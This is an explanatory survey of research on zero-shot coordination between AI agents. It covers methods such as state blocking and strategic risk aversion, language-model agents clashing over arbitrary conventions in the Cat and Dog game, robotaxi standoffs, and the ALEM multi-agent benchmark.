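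Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2026) report more success with adapting in context. In *CooT*, they trained a similar network to predict the best response to partners with hidden preferences, such as a liking for certain tasks. They report that it adapted to unseen partners within a few games and outperformed methods that rely on a varied population. They generated their test partners the same way as their training partners, whereas Jing and colleagues switched from trained partners to hand-written ones. This difference may explain much of the disagreement, and it suggests that the agents adapt within the range of behaviour they know but not far outside it.

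### State blocking

Kang and colleagues produce varied partners by making certain states unattractive to them:

1. Pick a state from earlier games, such as standing at a particular spot with an onion.
2. Train a partner to cook well while losing points for coming close to that state. It has to find another way to work.
3. Train the main agent on the ordinary score, half the time with these partners and half the time with copies of itself. It is not told which state its partner is avoiding.

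If r is the ordinary reward, s′ the state reached and b the blocked state, the partner's reward is

r − α / (distance from s′ to b + ε),

where α sets the size of the penalty and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. Some states are essential, such as picking up a plate, and blocking them would produce useless partners. The program therefore estimates how much each blocked state lowers the achievable score and gradually picks the costly ones less often.

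In the four-destination game, state blocking scored 982 in self-play and 957 in cross-play. The next best cross-play score was 236, from Fictitious Co-Play. The table gives the self-play score, then the cross-play score, for four kitchens in Kang and colleagues' tests.

| Kitchen | Plain self-play | Fictitious Co-Play | Cross-Environment Cooperation | State blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter Circuit | 158 / 32 | 103 / 107 | 82 / 52 | 246 / 168 |
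| Coordination Ring | 287 / 41 | 159 / 166 | 203 / 175 | 333 / 316 |
| Cramped Room | 253 / 187 | 224 / 227 | 221 / 219 | 257 / 256 |
| Forced Coordination | 200 / 10 | 128 / 140 | 112 / 81 | 193 / 160 |

The blocked partners account for much of the gain. Without them, the cross-play score in Counter Circuit fell from 168 to 38. In a test with 40 people, state blocking also scored highest in all five kitchens and had the fewest collisions per delivery.

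Some of the method's lead may come from tuning, because Kang and colleagues adjusted its settings for each environment and ran the competing methods from their official code. Both games also let every agent see everything, so the results provide little evidence about Hanabi, where conventions concern what a hint means rather than which route an agent takes.

### Strategic risk aversion

An agent can also fail with an unfamiliar partner because it has learned to let the other agent do the work. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, study this free-riding in a two-player game. If at least one player works, both receive 1, and each player who works loses 0.4. A pair in which one works and the other idles is stable, because the worker gets 0.6 and would get nothing by stopping, while the idler gets 1. But if two idlers from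 different pairs meet, neither gets anything.

Their remedy is to train each agent with a version of its partner that tries to lower the agent's payoff while staying fairly close to the partner's real behaviour. The agent chooses its policy x to maximise

min over p of [U(x, p) + (1/τ) KL(p, y)],

where y is the partner's real policy, p the altered one and U the agent's expected payoff. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far p departs from y. When τ is close to zero, any departure is very costly and the agent trains with its real partner. A large τ prepares it for something near the worst case.

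Suppose the partner works 99% of the time. Idling then gives an average reward of 0.99 and working gives 0.6, so an ordinary agent idles. With τ = 10, the value of idling under the formula drops to 0.46 because the altered partner is much less likely to work, so the agent works instead. With τ = 1, the value of idling is 0.98, and the agent still idles.

Qu and colleagues found the same pattern in a simplified Overcooked in which agents lost points for moving and colliding. Plain self-play always ended with one cook avoiding movement while the other worked. With enough risk aversion, both cooks worked, and their scores held up with unfamiliar partners. Cross-play was also steadier in a four-player version of Hanabi with only three colours and three numbers. In Tag, where two chasers try to catch a runner, the risk-averse agents did slightly worse with their training partners but better with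 new ones. The method also helped pairs of language models solve maths problems together.

This training is better suited to unreliable partners than to partners with an opposite convention. The divergence between a partner that always walks clockwise and one that always walks anticlockwise is infinite, so training that stays close to the first will never produce the second. Real policies usually keep a little randomness, which makes the divergence finite but possibly still very large.

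### Why the worst partners matter more than the average

A household robot may have the same partner for years. If it works badly with that person, its success in other homes doesn't help them. Suppose one robot scores 60 with everyone, while another scores 100 with 80% of people and 0 with the rest. The second has the higher average, 80, but is useless to one customer in five.

Some researchers therefore report the lower end of their results as well. *MetaMind* (Wang, Shelim and colleagues, 2026) trained teams to fight battles in the video game StarCraft, then replaced one member of each team with an agent from another training run. Its agents try to infer a teammate's goals and beliefs from its actions. MetaMind's median win rate was 62.7%, and its 25th percentile, which a quarter of results fall at or below, was 59.4%. For MARIE, a rival method, the figures were 25.9% and 23.0%. MetaMind's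 25th percentile was thus more than twice MARIE's median, which an average alone could not have shown.

MetaMind leads by about 37 percentage points at both levels, so the lower end confirms the general picture in this case. But the 25th percentile can miss serious failures. The robot that is useless to one customer in five would still score a perfect 100 there, so a careful test should also report the 5th percentile or the result for each kind of partner. MetaMind's agents got a little practice after the swap, so these figures don't measure zero-shot coordination.

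An agent that scores higher on average can still do worse in a particular kitchen. In *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) built an agent that guesses its partner's type during play and adapts to it. Across four kitchens with held-out partners, it averaged 431 points, while an agent trained only to respond well to a varied population of partners averaged 195. In the Forced Coordination kitchen, however, the adaptive agent scored 28 and the simpler one 70. Li and colleagues suspect that preparing for many kinds of partner, including uncooperative ones, made their agent worse at a task in which each cook has to stick to a fixed role.

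## The Cat and Dog game: language models from different makers

The agents that played Overcooked and Hanabi learned each game by practising it. A language-model agent, which uses a large language model to make its decisions, can read the rules of a new game and play without practising. It also draws on what its model learned from human writing, including habits for choosing between equally good options. If all models had picked up the same habits, they could coordinate with strangers better than the Overcooked agents did. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) at the University of Oxford tested this in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* and found that models from different makers often fail to coordinate even in a two-move game.

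### The rules and the arithmetic

In the Cat and Dog game, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, chosen at random. Bob sits behind a wall and can't see it. Both players know the rules and share every gain and loss. Alice moves first and has four options:

- She can bail, which ends the game and earns the pair 1 point.
- She can remove the wall, which costs 5 points and lets Bob see the animal.
- She can turn on a light on Bob's side, free of charge.
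- She can leave the light off, also free of charge.

If Alice has not bailed, Bob either names the animal or bails for 0.5 points. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10.

Removing the wall is safe. Bob sees the animal and names it, so the pair ends with 10 − 5 = 5 points. Using the light could earn the full 10, but only if Bob reads it as Alice meant it. If he guesses, and reads it correctly with probability p, the expected score is

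10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10.

This exceeds 5 only when p is above 0.75. The two possible conventions, "on means cat" and "on means dog", work equally well. If the players have no reason to expect one rather than the other, p is 0.5 and the expected score is 0, which is worse than bailing. Alice should therefore remove the wall when playing with a stranger.

Even a fairly popular convention isn't good enough. If 70% of possible partners take a lit bulb to mean a cat, Alice averages 4 points by following that convention and loses 10 points with each of the other 30%.

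Bob's threshold is much lower than Alice's. Once she has used the light, guessing earns him an average of 20p − 10 points and bailing earns 0.5, so he should guess whenever p is above 0.525. A Bob who leans only slightly towards one reading will guess, so Alice cannot rely on him to bail when her signal is ambiguous.

### Nine games and two kinds of agent

Hayler and colleagues used Cat and Dog as one of nine main games, each isolating one difficulty in coordination. In some, two players must decide who goes first. In others, they must pick the same item from several equally good ones, or one player must use a move to tell the other about a hidden card.

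The researchers tested two kinds of agent. A text agent reads the rules, its role and the game so far, and replies with its next move. A code agent reads the rules before the game starts and writes a program that can play both roles. The researchers could then pair Alice from one program with Bob from another, and swap the roles to make the comparison fair. They tested code agents in three ways: with both roles from one program, with programs from separate runs of the same model, and with programs from different models. Because of cost, text agents played only with copies of themselves in most games, but in Cat and Dog they also played with agents from other makers.

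Both kinds of agent were told in their instructions that their partners would be independently built, and were asked to play in a way that would work with such partners. Not knowing what was being tested therefore doesn't explain their failures.

### Opposite conventions, each called natural

In one game, Google's Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 played Bob. Gemini wrote in its reasoning that nothing favoured either meaning of the light and that removing the wall was very safe. It chose the light anyway, on the grounds that an action usually goes with the first option, the cat. GPT-5.2 reasoned that a light is an active warning, so it naturally means a dog. It did not consider bailing, and the pair lost 10 points.

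Text agents from different makers scored well below the safe 5 points overall. Copies of the same model weren't reliable either. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast failed (scored zero or less) in 53% of its Cat and Dog games with a copy of itself, and GPT-5.2 failed in 9%. Hayler and colleagues consider these two models' failure rates high in seven of the nine games, where they ranged from 4% to 53%. The lower rates are hard to tell from chance, since 4% means two failures in 50 games, but an agent that understood such simple games should almost never fail.

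Each model played Alice 100 times in the same situation. Several, including Grok 4.1 Fast and Alibaba's largest Qwen model, turned on the light regardless of which animal they saw, so Bob could not learn from it which animal was there. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, found the safe policy. As Alice they nearly always removed the wall, and as Bob they bailed when they received a signal they could not interpret.

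The researchers then told the models that their partner was an identical copy. GPT-5.2 went from removing the wall in about 75% of cases to about 5%, and turned the light on for both animals. Qwen3-14B and OLMo also became less careful, and now removed the wall only about half the time when they saw a dog. In principle, knowing that the partner was a copy should have helped, because a model with a stable idea of the natural convention could expect its copy to share it. But the models had no convention that they used consistently, even though they behaved as if they shared one with their copies.

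The effect of incompatible conventions is clearer in code agents, because each program follows its convention every time. Across five models, programs averaged 9.75 points in Cat and Dog when the same program played both roles. When programs from different models played the two roles, they averaged −0.51 points and failed 51% of the time, close to the score of 0 and 50% failure rate expected of players with no convention in common.

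Some models were consistent across separate runs. Programs from separate GPT-5.2 runs averaged 9.54 when paired with each other and −3.03 when paired with programs from other models. But programs from separate runs of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 averaged −7.50 with each other, although that figure comes from only three pairings. Buying every agent from the same maker therefore doesn't guarantee that they will agree.

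### Newer models and longer reasoning

Hayler and colleagues also tested three newer models as Alice, at several levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much reasoning a model writes before it answers. The table shows how often each model removed the wall.

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |
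| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |

More reasoning clearly helped Claude Opus 5. If its remaining signals had an even chance of success, a removal rate of 74% would give an average score of about 3.7, compared with 0 at low effort. GPT-5.6 Sol is generally a much stronger model than the older GPT-5.2, but it removed the wall far less often.

The smaller GPT-5 mini's average score with a copy of itself fell from 3.23 at low reasoning effort to 0.86 at high effort, because longer reasoning more often led it to believe in a shared convention. Grok 4.1 Fast scored between −0.75 and 1.20, with no clear trend given the size of the errors. Longer reasoning can reveal that a convention is arbitrary, but it can also produce a better argument for following it anyway. A buyer therefore can't use a model's capability or reasoning effort to predict how well it will work with a stranger.

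### How wording helps and harms

Making the light red or blue instead of on or off, or writing the rules in German, doesn't change the payoffs in Cat and Dog, so an agent that reasoned only from the payoffs would play every version the same way. But GPT models removed the wall more often with the coloured light, while Qwen3-14B removed it less often and bailed more, especially in German.

Wording can help when it suggests the same convention to everyone. In a card game called Tiny Hanabi, the first player holds card 1 or card 2 and plays A, B or C. The second player sees that move and responds. If both play B, they always earn 8 points, but they earn 10 if the second player correctly understands a signal. In a version where two signalling conventions work equally well, code agents from different models averaged 9.53 points. Most of them matched A with 1 and C with 2, following alphabetical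 and numerical order. An agent trained to ignore arbitrary labels would have chosen the safe 8 points.

The same habit is harmful in the original version of Tiny Hanabi, where only the reverse convention, A for 2 and C for 1, earns 10 with every combination of cards. Some code agents worked this out from the payoffs, but others followed the order of the letters. Mixed pairs averaged 6.48, less than they would have earned by always playing B.

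Hayler and colleagues built another game to study this conflict. Two players each choose a lever and need to choose the same one. One lever gives a reward of 1.01, the highest available, and another is described as a "big red arrow". Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs, Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the highest reward, and other models switched between the two. In the lever game that Hu and colleagues used to explain Other-Play, only one lever stood out, so the agents could coordinate by choosing it. Here two levers stand out, so one player may choose the arrow while the other chooses the highest reward.

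Alphabetical order is unreliable for another reason. Many code agents in Cat and Dog put "cat" before "dog" and then tried to order the light's states. Some put "on" first, while others treated off and on as 0 and 1, which puts "off" first. The order of the animals also depends on the language, since in German *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat). Suppose Alice reads English rules, Bob reads German ones, and both let a lit bulb stand for the first animal in the alphabet. Bob will then be wrong every time, although both follow the same rule. The researchers did not test such a pair, but agents that use the same website in different languages could have this problem.

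In a game called Hint-Guess, text agents used meaning much as people do. One player knows which card in the other's hand is the target and shows one of its own cards as a hint. The text agents did about as well as human players, who succeed 75% of the time. They could even use a hint that did not resemble the target, by reasoning about why their partner had not shown a different card.

The models occasionally failed in ways a person would not. In one game the target was card 1C, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed its own 1C. Grok 4.1 Fast ignored the match. It sorted both hands, found that 1C came second in its partner's, and chose the second card in its own, 2A. Code agents used sorting schemes like this much more often and did poorly.

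### A shared text of principles

Designers of ordinary learning agents can agree on a training method, such as Other-Play, without knowing which games their agents will face. Hayler and colleagues propose that developers of language-model agents similarly agree on a short text of coordination principles and add it to their agents' instructions. They call this text a coordination-friendly definition.

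The hand-written version rules out any policy that depends on an arbitrary convention. The agent must ask whether it could replace its signalling convention with an equivalent one, and whether two players in the same position could swap roles. If either answer is yes, it should avoid that policy. In Cat and Dog, "on means cat" fails the first test, so the remaining option is to remove the wall.

The researchers also had a program search for a better text:

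1. GPT-5.4 writes five short candidate texts.
2. Grok 4.1 Fast writes programs for two of the games without seeing any of the texts. A critic, also a language model, then revises the programs to comply with one candidate.
3. The search program plays the revised programs against one another and records their average cross-play score as the candidate's score.
4. GPT-5.4 alters one of the best candidates, for example by adding, removing or rewording a principle. The search keeps the new text if it beats its parent in a quick test and no existing candidate is better overall on the two games.

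After 20 rounds of changes, the search produced a text about a third as long as the hand-written one. It tells agents to prefer actions that remain reasonable under several interpretations the partner might plausibly make, and to avoid actions that work only if the partner infers one unstated reason. It worked better than the hand-written text for Grok 4.1 Fast as a text agent, although the search had used only code agents. It also modestly improved results when code agents from different models played together.

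The hand-written text solved Cat and Dog almost completely. Text agents removed the wall every time, and the failure rate of mixed code agents fell from 51% to 1%. In a later test with Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2 as text agents, every pairing scored exactly 5. Without the text, pairs of different models averaged about 2.9. Worked examples of good play in other games raised this to about 4.8, but some pairs still lost points. With five games per pairing, chance could account for much of the improvement from the examples, but it is much less likely to explain why every pairing with the shared text scored 5.

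With copies of the same model, the hand-written text reduced failures in six of the nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. These counts overstate the remedy's benefit, because fewer failures did not always mean higher scores. Each cell in the table shows the number without the text, then the number with it.

| Game | Grok 4.1 Fast, failures | Grok 4.1 Fast, score | GPT-5.2, failures | GPT-5.2, score |
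|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | 53% / 0% | −0.8 / 5.0 | 9% / 0% | 4.5 / 5.0 |
| Tiny Hanabi | 23% / 5% | 7.4 / 8.2 | 10% / 18% | 8.9 / 7.6 |
| Ad-Hoc Conventions | 4% / 0% | 95.8 / 50.0 | 16% / 0% | 82.7 / 50.0 |
| Brittle Bridge | 14% / 30% | −150 / −16 | 10% / 10% | −13.0 / −13.7 |

Grok failed less often in six games, and its average score rose clearly in three of them. GPT-5.2 failed less often in five games, but its average rose in only two of them, both times by little more than the margin of error.

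### Too much coordination and too little

The Ad-Hoc Conventions game explains much of this difference. It is Cat and Dog played ten times in a row with the same partner, using levers and symbols instead of animals and a light. After each round, Bob learns the right answer, so he can work out what Alice's signals mean.

Suppose Alice follows one convention for all ten rounds. Bob bails in the first round for 0.5 points, sees what her signal meant, and guesses correctly in the other nine. The pair earns 0.5 + 9 × 10 = 90.5 points. If Alice instead gives up points to reveal the answer in every round, they earn 50. In a game of n rounds, learning the convention earns 10(n − 1) + 0.5 points and revealing earns 5n, so learning earns more when n is at least 2. If Bob guessed wrong in the first round instead of bailing, the pair would still earn 80 points over ten rounds.

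With the hand-written text, both models scored exactly 50, which means they took the safe option every time and never built a convention. Hayler and colleagues call this under-coordination. The opposite mistake, over-coordination, is relying on a convention that a partner may not share. A convention that was arbitrary in the first round is no longer arbitrary once the partner has seen it work, but the hand-written text doesn't account for this change. Off-belief learning has a similar weakness because it treats a partner's past actions as if they had been random.

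Hayler and colleagues consider under-coordination less serious than over-coordination, which can end in disaster. Results from the game Brittle Bridge support their view. Two players must cross a bridge that collapses if both stay on it for more than one turn in a row, and a collapse loses them 1,000 points. Without the text, Grok's pairs collapsed the bridge in about one game in seven. With the text, they failed more often, but only because each player waited for the other to step on first, which wasted turns without collapsing the bridge.

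How much harm waiting does depends on the setting, however. In the San Francisco blackout, cars that waited for confirmation held up an ambulance. A text for general use would have to tell agents when to stop being careful, for example after several turns without anyone moving.

It would also need broad adoption, though not always by everyone. In Cat and Dog, if Alice follows the text, she scores 5 with any Bob who names the animal he sees. If only Bob follows it, his best option when she sends an ambiguous signal is to bail for 0.5 points. On the bridge, one cautious player and one bold one may do better than two cautious ones.

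### From toy games to narrow streets

The games are simple enough that the best policy is usually known. This makes a failure easier to interpret than in Overcooked, where a low score may come from a kitchen state the agent has never seen. But an agent that uses the light may have reasoned badly about its partner, or may not have noticed that they had no shared convention, and Hayler and colleagues say that their experiments do not separate these two explanations.

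They describe success in these games as "necessary but not sufficient" for coordination in the real world. It is plausibly not sufficient, since real tasks also require planning and adaptation. The same errors appear in their small version of Hanabi, which has three colours, three numbers and a single life. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro told GPT-5.2 which of its cards were 1s, to point out a newly drawn card it could play. The hint also covered an older 1 that duplicated a card already on the table. GPT-5.2 assumed that a partner would only hint at useful cards, played the older card, and ended the game with no points. Neither shared text improved Hanabi scores.

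The claim that success in these games is necessary goes too far. Outside them, agents can often send a message, watch a partner hesitate or follow a published rule, so an agent that is poor at guessing unspoken conventions may still manage well. Mixed teams on longer tasks, such as those in the generated world ALEM, test this better. The toy games matter most for encounters where no rule settles the question and there is little time to work one out.

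A video from July 2024 shows two Waymo cars at a narrow passage, each trying to let the other go first. Yielding works well with human drivers, who usually take the gap, but when both cars yield, neither moves. Hayler and colleagues modelled one game, Narrow Tunnel, on this kind of encounter.

In the game, two players start at opposite ends of a tunnel and must swap places, but the middle tile has room for only one. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a program in which the player heading right waits, while in GPT-5.2's program that player goes first. If Claude's program controls the player heading right and GPT-5.2's controls the other, both players wait. If the programs switch players, both players try to enter the middle tile at once, and the rules block them both. Code agents from different models failed in 17% of games, compared with at most 2% for text agents playing with copies of themselves.

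The comparison with the filmed cars is therefore loose. Both were Waymos, so the equivalent in the game is a pair of copies, which rarely failed. The players in the tunnel also know which of them is heading left and which right, and can use that difference to break the tie. Waymo could give its own cars a similar rule, such as letting the car heading closer to north go first. The rule wouldn't help when a Waymo meets another company's car unless that company adopted it too.

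World Journal's *誰會讓路？*, a Chinese-language news report, describes a video of such a meeting between three robotaxis, from Waymo, Zoox and Tesla, on a narrow street in Austin with parked cars on both sides. The Zoox backed up to let the oncoming Waymo through until a parked car blocked it. The Waymo kept following it closely, although there was by then room to pass. The video does not show how the standoff ended. Supercar Blondie's *Tesla Robotaxi and Waymo come head-to-head in Texas, see how they react* describes another case, in which a Tesla and a Waymo faced each other at a narrow opening for five minutes before the Tesla gave way. Viewers suspected that a remote operator had stepped in, so the cars may not have resolved it themselves.

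Some filmed standoffs have causes other than a failure to agree on who goes first. ABC30's *3 Waymo self-driving cars in 'standoff' cause traffic jam in San Francisco* (2025) reports that three Waymos blocked a dead-end street on 6 December 2025. Waymo said two of them had touched at low speed while turning round, according to KTVU's *Waymo standoff in San Francisco goes viral, company responds*. In California Insider's *Waymo Vehicle ‘Standoff’ in San Francisco Street Exposes a Weakness*, the AI expert Banafa argues that cars which each act independently to stay safe can confuse one another in tight spaces. His explanation fits a standoff between two Waymos in Miami Beach, which ended when one of them turned right, according to Miami New Times' *Waymo standoff blocks Miami Beach intersection*.

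These videos show that driverless cars can get stuck with one another, but not how often, because people film the standoffs and not the many times two robotaxis pass without trouble. To estimate a failure rate, companies would have to record every narrow encounter between driverless cars, including who made each car and whether a person had to help.

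## ALEM: teams of language models in a generated world

The players in Cat and Dog had one ambiguous signal and could not talk. On a longer job, agents can exchange messages, divide the work and try again after a mistake. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, June 2026, revised in November) tests how well language models do this. Its benchmark, ALEM, puts three agents in a survival game and generates a new map and new joint tasks for every episode.

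### How the world works

ALEM builds on Craftax, a game in which players gather wood and stone, make tools, fight monsters and descend through nine levels. Each team has a warrior, a forager and a miner, who must eat, drink and sleep. An episode ends when all three are dead or after 10,000 steps. At every step, each agent reads a description of its surroundings and picks one action. It can also send its teammates a short message and write itself a private note.

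The joint tasks differ in how closely the agents must time their actions:

- **Simultaneous action:** some trees fall only if three agents stand on different sides and chop in the same step.
- **Handover:** one agent starts building a shelter, and another must finish it within a few steps or the site resets.
- **Long-range dependence:** one agent gathers wood for a pickaxe, which lets another agent mine stone much later.

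Many games generate new maps but keep the same joint tasks, so agents can learn the pattern. ALEM also varies which trees, rocks, monsters and building sites require agents to act together, how they must do so, and how many must take part. An agent that chopped down one tree alone may need two partners for the next.

A single number, α, sets the difficulty, at 0.3 on Easy, 0.6 on Medium and 0.9 on Hard. Specialists always succeed at their own jobs, while other agents succeed with probability 1 − α. Making a pickaxe is the miner's job, so a warrior who tries it succeeds 70% of the time on Easy but only 10% on Hard, where it needs ten attempts on average. As α rises, more joint tasks require all three agents, and the time limit for a handover shrinks from 9–17 steps on Easy to 3–6 on Hard. The map and the number of joint tasks stay the same.

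### What the teams scored

A team earns points the first time any member reaches an achievement. Ordinary achievements, such as making an iron sword, are worth up to 217 points in all, and joint ones up to 159. Tessera and colleagues report the base score and the coordination score as percentages of these two maximums. The total score is therefore a weighted average:

total = (217 × base + 159 × coordination) / 376.

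Each of the 13 language models tested worked in a team of three copies of itself. The average total score was about 6% at every difficulty. The table shows some of the results on Hard, along with those of agents trained in ALEM by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by rewards).

| Team | Base | Coordination | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.8% | 17.5% | 15.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.8% | 4.2% | 8.6% |
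| Gemma 4 31B | 7.3% | 8.8% | 8.0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 5.9% | 9.5% | 7.4% |
| Average of 13 language models | 5.6% | 6.9% | 6.2% |
| Trained agents, 100 million steps | 12.2% | 5.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained agents, 1 billion steps | 13.6% | 17.6% | 15.3% |
| Human team | 24.4% | 18.9% | 22.1% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, without any practice, coordinated about as well as agents trained for a billion steps. This comparison is imprecise because Gemini played only ten episodes per difficulty, and the 95% confidence interval for its coordination score runs from 13.5% to 21.5%. GPT-5.4 also played ten, and the other models played 20.

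The human result is even less certain. Three of the researchers played a single session on Hard and stopped after 455 of the 10,000 steps, while all three were still alive. They might have scored more if they had continued, but one session by people who built the game is weak evidence of how people in general would do. Their lead over Gemini also came almost entirely from base tasks. They were only 1.4 points ahead on coordination, although they reached their score in fewer steps. Gemini's episodes on Hard lasted about 1,100 steps on average, judging by the number of decisions in its logs.

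Raising α from Easy to Hard lowered the total score of the agents trained for a billion steps from 21.4% to 15.3%. The language models' average hardly changed, but most of them rarely got beyond the basic achievements on any setting, so their scores had little room to fall.

Building together was especially difficult. The agents have to gather materials, meet at a site and then act together. They get no reward for the joint task until the end. The agents trained for a billion steps earned none of the building rewards. Trial and error seldom produces the whole sequence, so they had almost no successes to learn from. Gemini earned 7% of these rewards, and no other language model earned more than 2%. Gemini may have had an advantage because it could read the rules and plan the sequence.

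### Messages, notes and reasoning

To find out what helps agents coordinate, Tessera and colleagues removed one aid at a time from Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemma 4 31B on Hard. They turned off Gemma's reasoning but could only reduce Gemini's to its lowest setting.

| Change | Gemini, coordination | Gemini, base | Gemma, coordination | Gemma, base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.5% | 13.8% | 8.8% | 7.3% |
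| No messages | 5.3% | 11.6% | 3.8% | 8.3% |
| No private notes | 13.1% | 13.6% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Less or no reasoning | 9.7% | 10.3% | 5.5% | 4.6% |

Without messages, Gemini's coordination score fell by 70% and Gemma's by 57%, while their base scores changed much less. The agents mostly used messages to announce plans and give instructions, and fewer than 2% contained a question. Gemini's messages dealt with timing more often than Gemma's (36% versus 22%), which helps when several agents must act in the same step.

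Less reasoning lowered both scores for both models. Removing private notes worsened coordination only for Gemini, perhaps because the two models used their notes differently. In a sample of notes from all three difficulties, 69% of Gemini's contained an ordered plan, compared with 33% of Gemma's. Gemma mostly wrote down its position and health, which the next observation would include again. However, another Gemini model classified the notes, and the researchers did not check its judgements against those of human readers.

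Neither model often used its notes to record what had gone wrong. Words such as "tried", "failed" or "earlier" appeared in only 9% of Gemini's notes and 7% of Gemma's. Agents could see only their last eight observations and actions, so an agent that found a route blocked could forget this and try it again ten steps later.

### Teams of different models

Tessera and colleagues also tested six mixed teams on Hard. They compared each team's score with the average score of its three models when each played with copies of itself. All six mixed teams coordinated worse, by 3.3 percentage points on average. Five of the six did better on base tasks, and the average gain was 1.1 points.

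The researchers suggest that different models may have trouble aligning how they communicate or plan. The clashes in Cat and Dog make that plausible, but the same pattern could appear even if the models understood each other perfectly. Suppose a strong agent does its part of a task 90% of the time and two weaker agents each do theirs 50% of the time. If a joint task needs all three parts, a team of three copies of the strong agent succeeds 73% of the time and a team of three copies of either weaker agent succeeds 12.5% of the time, which averages to 33% across the three models. The mixed team succeeds only 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 22.5% of the time.

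A base task needs only one success, so teams of copies average 91.6% and the mixed team reaches 97.5%. Mixing agents of unequal ability therefore lowers the coordination score and raises the base score, even when their habits do not conflict.

A comparison of two mixed teams hints that habits matter too. One team combined three Gemma models of different sizes, and the other combined models from three makers (GPT-5.4, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.6-27B). The two teams' models had a similar range of coordination scores when each worked with copies of itself. The all-Gemma team lost 1.3 coordination points, while the other team lost 3.0. The difference could easily be chance, since the first team ran 20 episodes and the second ran ten.

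The coordination score also depended on which model played which role. A team of Gemini and two Gemma models scored 5.0% when Gemini was the warrior. When the researchers rotated the roles and made Gemini the miner, the team scored 8.6%, still below the 11.9% average for teams made up of copies of a single model.

### Is coordination a separate bottleneck?

Tessera and colleagues conclude that weak coordination limits these agents, separately from any lack of skill at the game. GPT-5.4 is their clearest example. It had the second-highest base score among the language models at every difficulty, but on Hard the much smaller Gemma 4 26B scored more than twice as high on coordination. GPT-5.4 helped its teammates in simple ways and traded resources more often than any other model, but it was much less successful at tasks that required a shared plan.

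But GPT-5.4 is an exception. Across all 13 models on Hard, the correlation between base and coordination scores is 0.71, rising to 0.94 without GPT-5.4. Some of this link is built into the game, because a team that never finds iron can't build a forge together. Still, for most models, the base score is a good guide to the coordination score.

The researchers also compared one Gemma 4 31B agent with teams of three copies in the same world. The single agent had a base score of 12.8%. A team without special roles or joint tasks scored 11.4%, and a team with roles scored 10.1%. In the full version of ALEM on Hard, the team's base score was 7.3%, or 43% below the single agent's. The teams scored lower even though a team gets credit when any one of its members succeeds.

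Only part of that drop is evidence that the world became harder. In another test on Hard, the researchers gave Gemma a full guide to the game but left out the rules for joint tasks and the hints about which objects needed them. Its team scored 10.1% on base tasks and 0.7% on coordination. With the rules and hints, the coordination score rose to 8.8% and the base score fell to 7.3%. The world was the same both times, so the base score probably fell because the agents were spending time on joint tasks. Only the smaller drop, from 12.8% to 10.1%, remains as evidence that teammates make the game harder, and the researchers caution that the confidence intervals of neighbouring steps overlap.

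The same test shows that knowing Craftax from training data is not enough to coordinate in ALEM. It also shows how much the agents are normally helped by descriptions, which may state, for example, that a tree needs three agents at once. In an unfamiliar real situation, agents would often have to discover such requirements themselves, so ALEM's standard scores probably overstate how well these teams would do there.

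The text interface may also contribute to the low scores. A language model has to work out from coordinates which side of a tree is free, and simultaneous tasks require two or three agents to get this right at once. Gemma without reasoning sometimes filled its notes with confused attempts to decide which way to face. The human players could see the free side in a picture of the map, so their lead may come partly from the display.

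Badly formatted replies don't explain the results. The software could read only about 62% of Gemma 4 26B's replies on Hard, but GPT-5.4 gave a readable action every time and still coordinated poorly. To isolate spatial reasoning, researchers could add a command such as "go to the west side of the tree" and see whether coordination scores rise.

Tessera and colleagues maintain a public leaderboard alongside the paper. The paper itself includes no Claude models and no OpenAI model later than GPT-5.4, so its results don't show whether Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, which did very well on ARC-AGI-3, would also coordinate better.

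### Split mazes and partly conflicting interests

In *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026), two agents had copies of a small maze with different cells hidden, so each needed information from the other, and they had to agree on every move. When 32 models were each paired with a copy of themselves, nearly all did worse than when one agent had both partial maps. Because the single agent had to combine the same information, this is stronger evidence that collaborating lowers performance than the single-agent test in ALEM. Some pairs misunderstood each other's coordinates. One Grok 3 agent gave the row first and its copy read the column first, and neither noticed because the start and goal, (1,1) and (5,5), are the same in either order. A clear opening message helped a good deal. Pairs of OpenAI's o3 and the weaker GPT-4.1 mini completed 77% of the route on average when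 o3 spoke first and 62% when it spoke second. Results also improved substantially when o3 wrote only the opening message and a second copy of the weaker model then took over. Bringing o3 in later helped less, probably because it tended to copy the weaker model's way of communicating.

Working alone can also be the right choice. In *Who Takes the Lead?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), an agent and a person each controlled a figure in a maze and shared the goal of reaching a target in as few turns as possible. Models that could reliably solve the maze alone almost always acted on their own when the person had no advantage. When the person had a shorter route, these models involved the person in about 80% of their first decisions. Command R, the weakest of the four models, did not make this distinction. This fits the ALEM results, where individual skill and coordination were correlated for most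 models.

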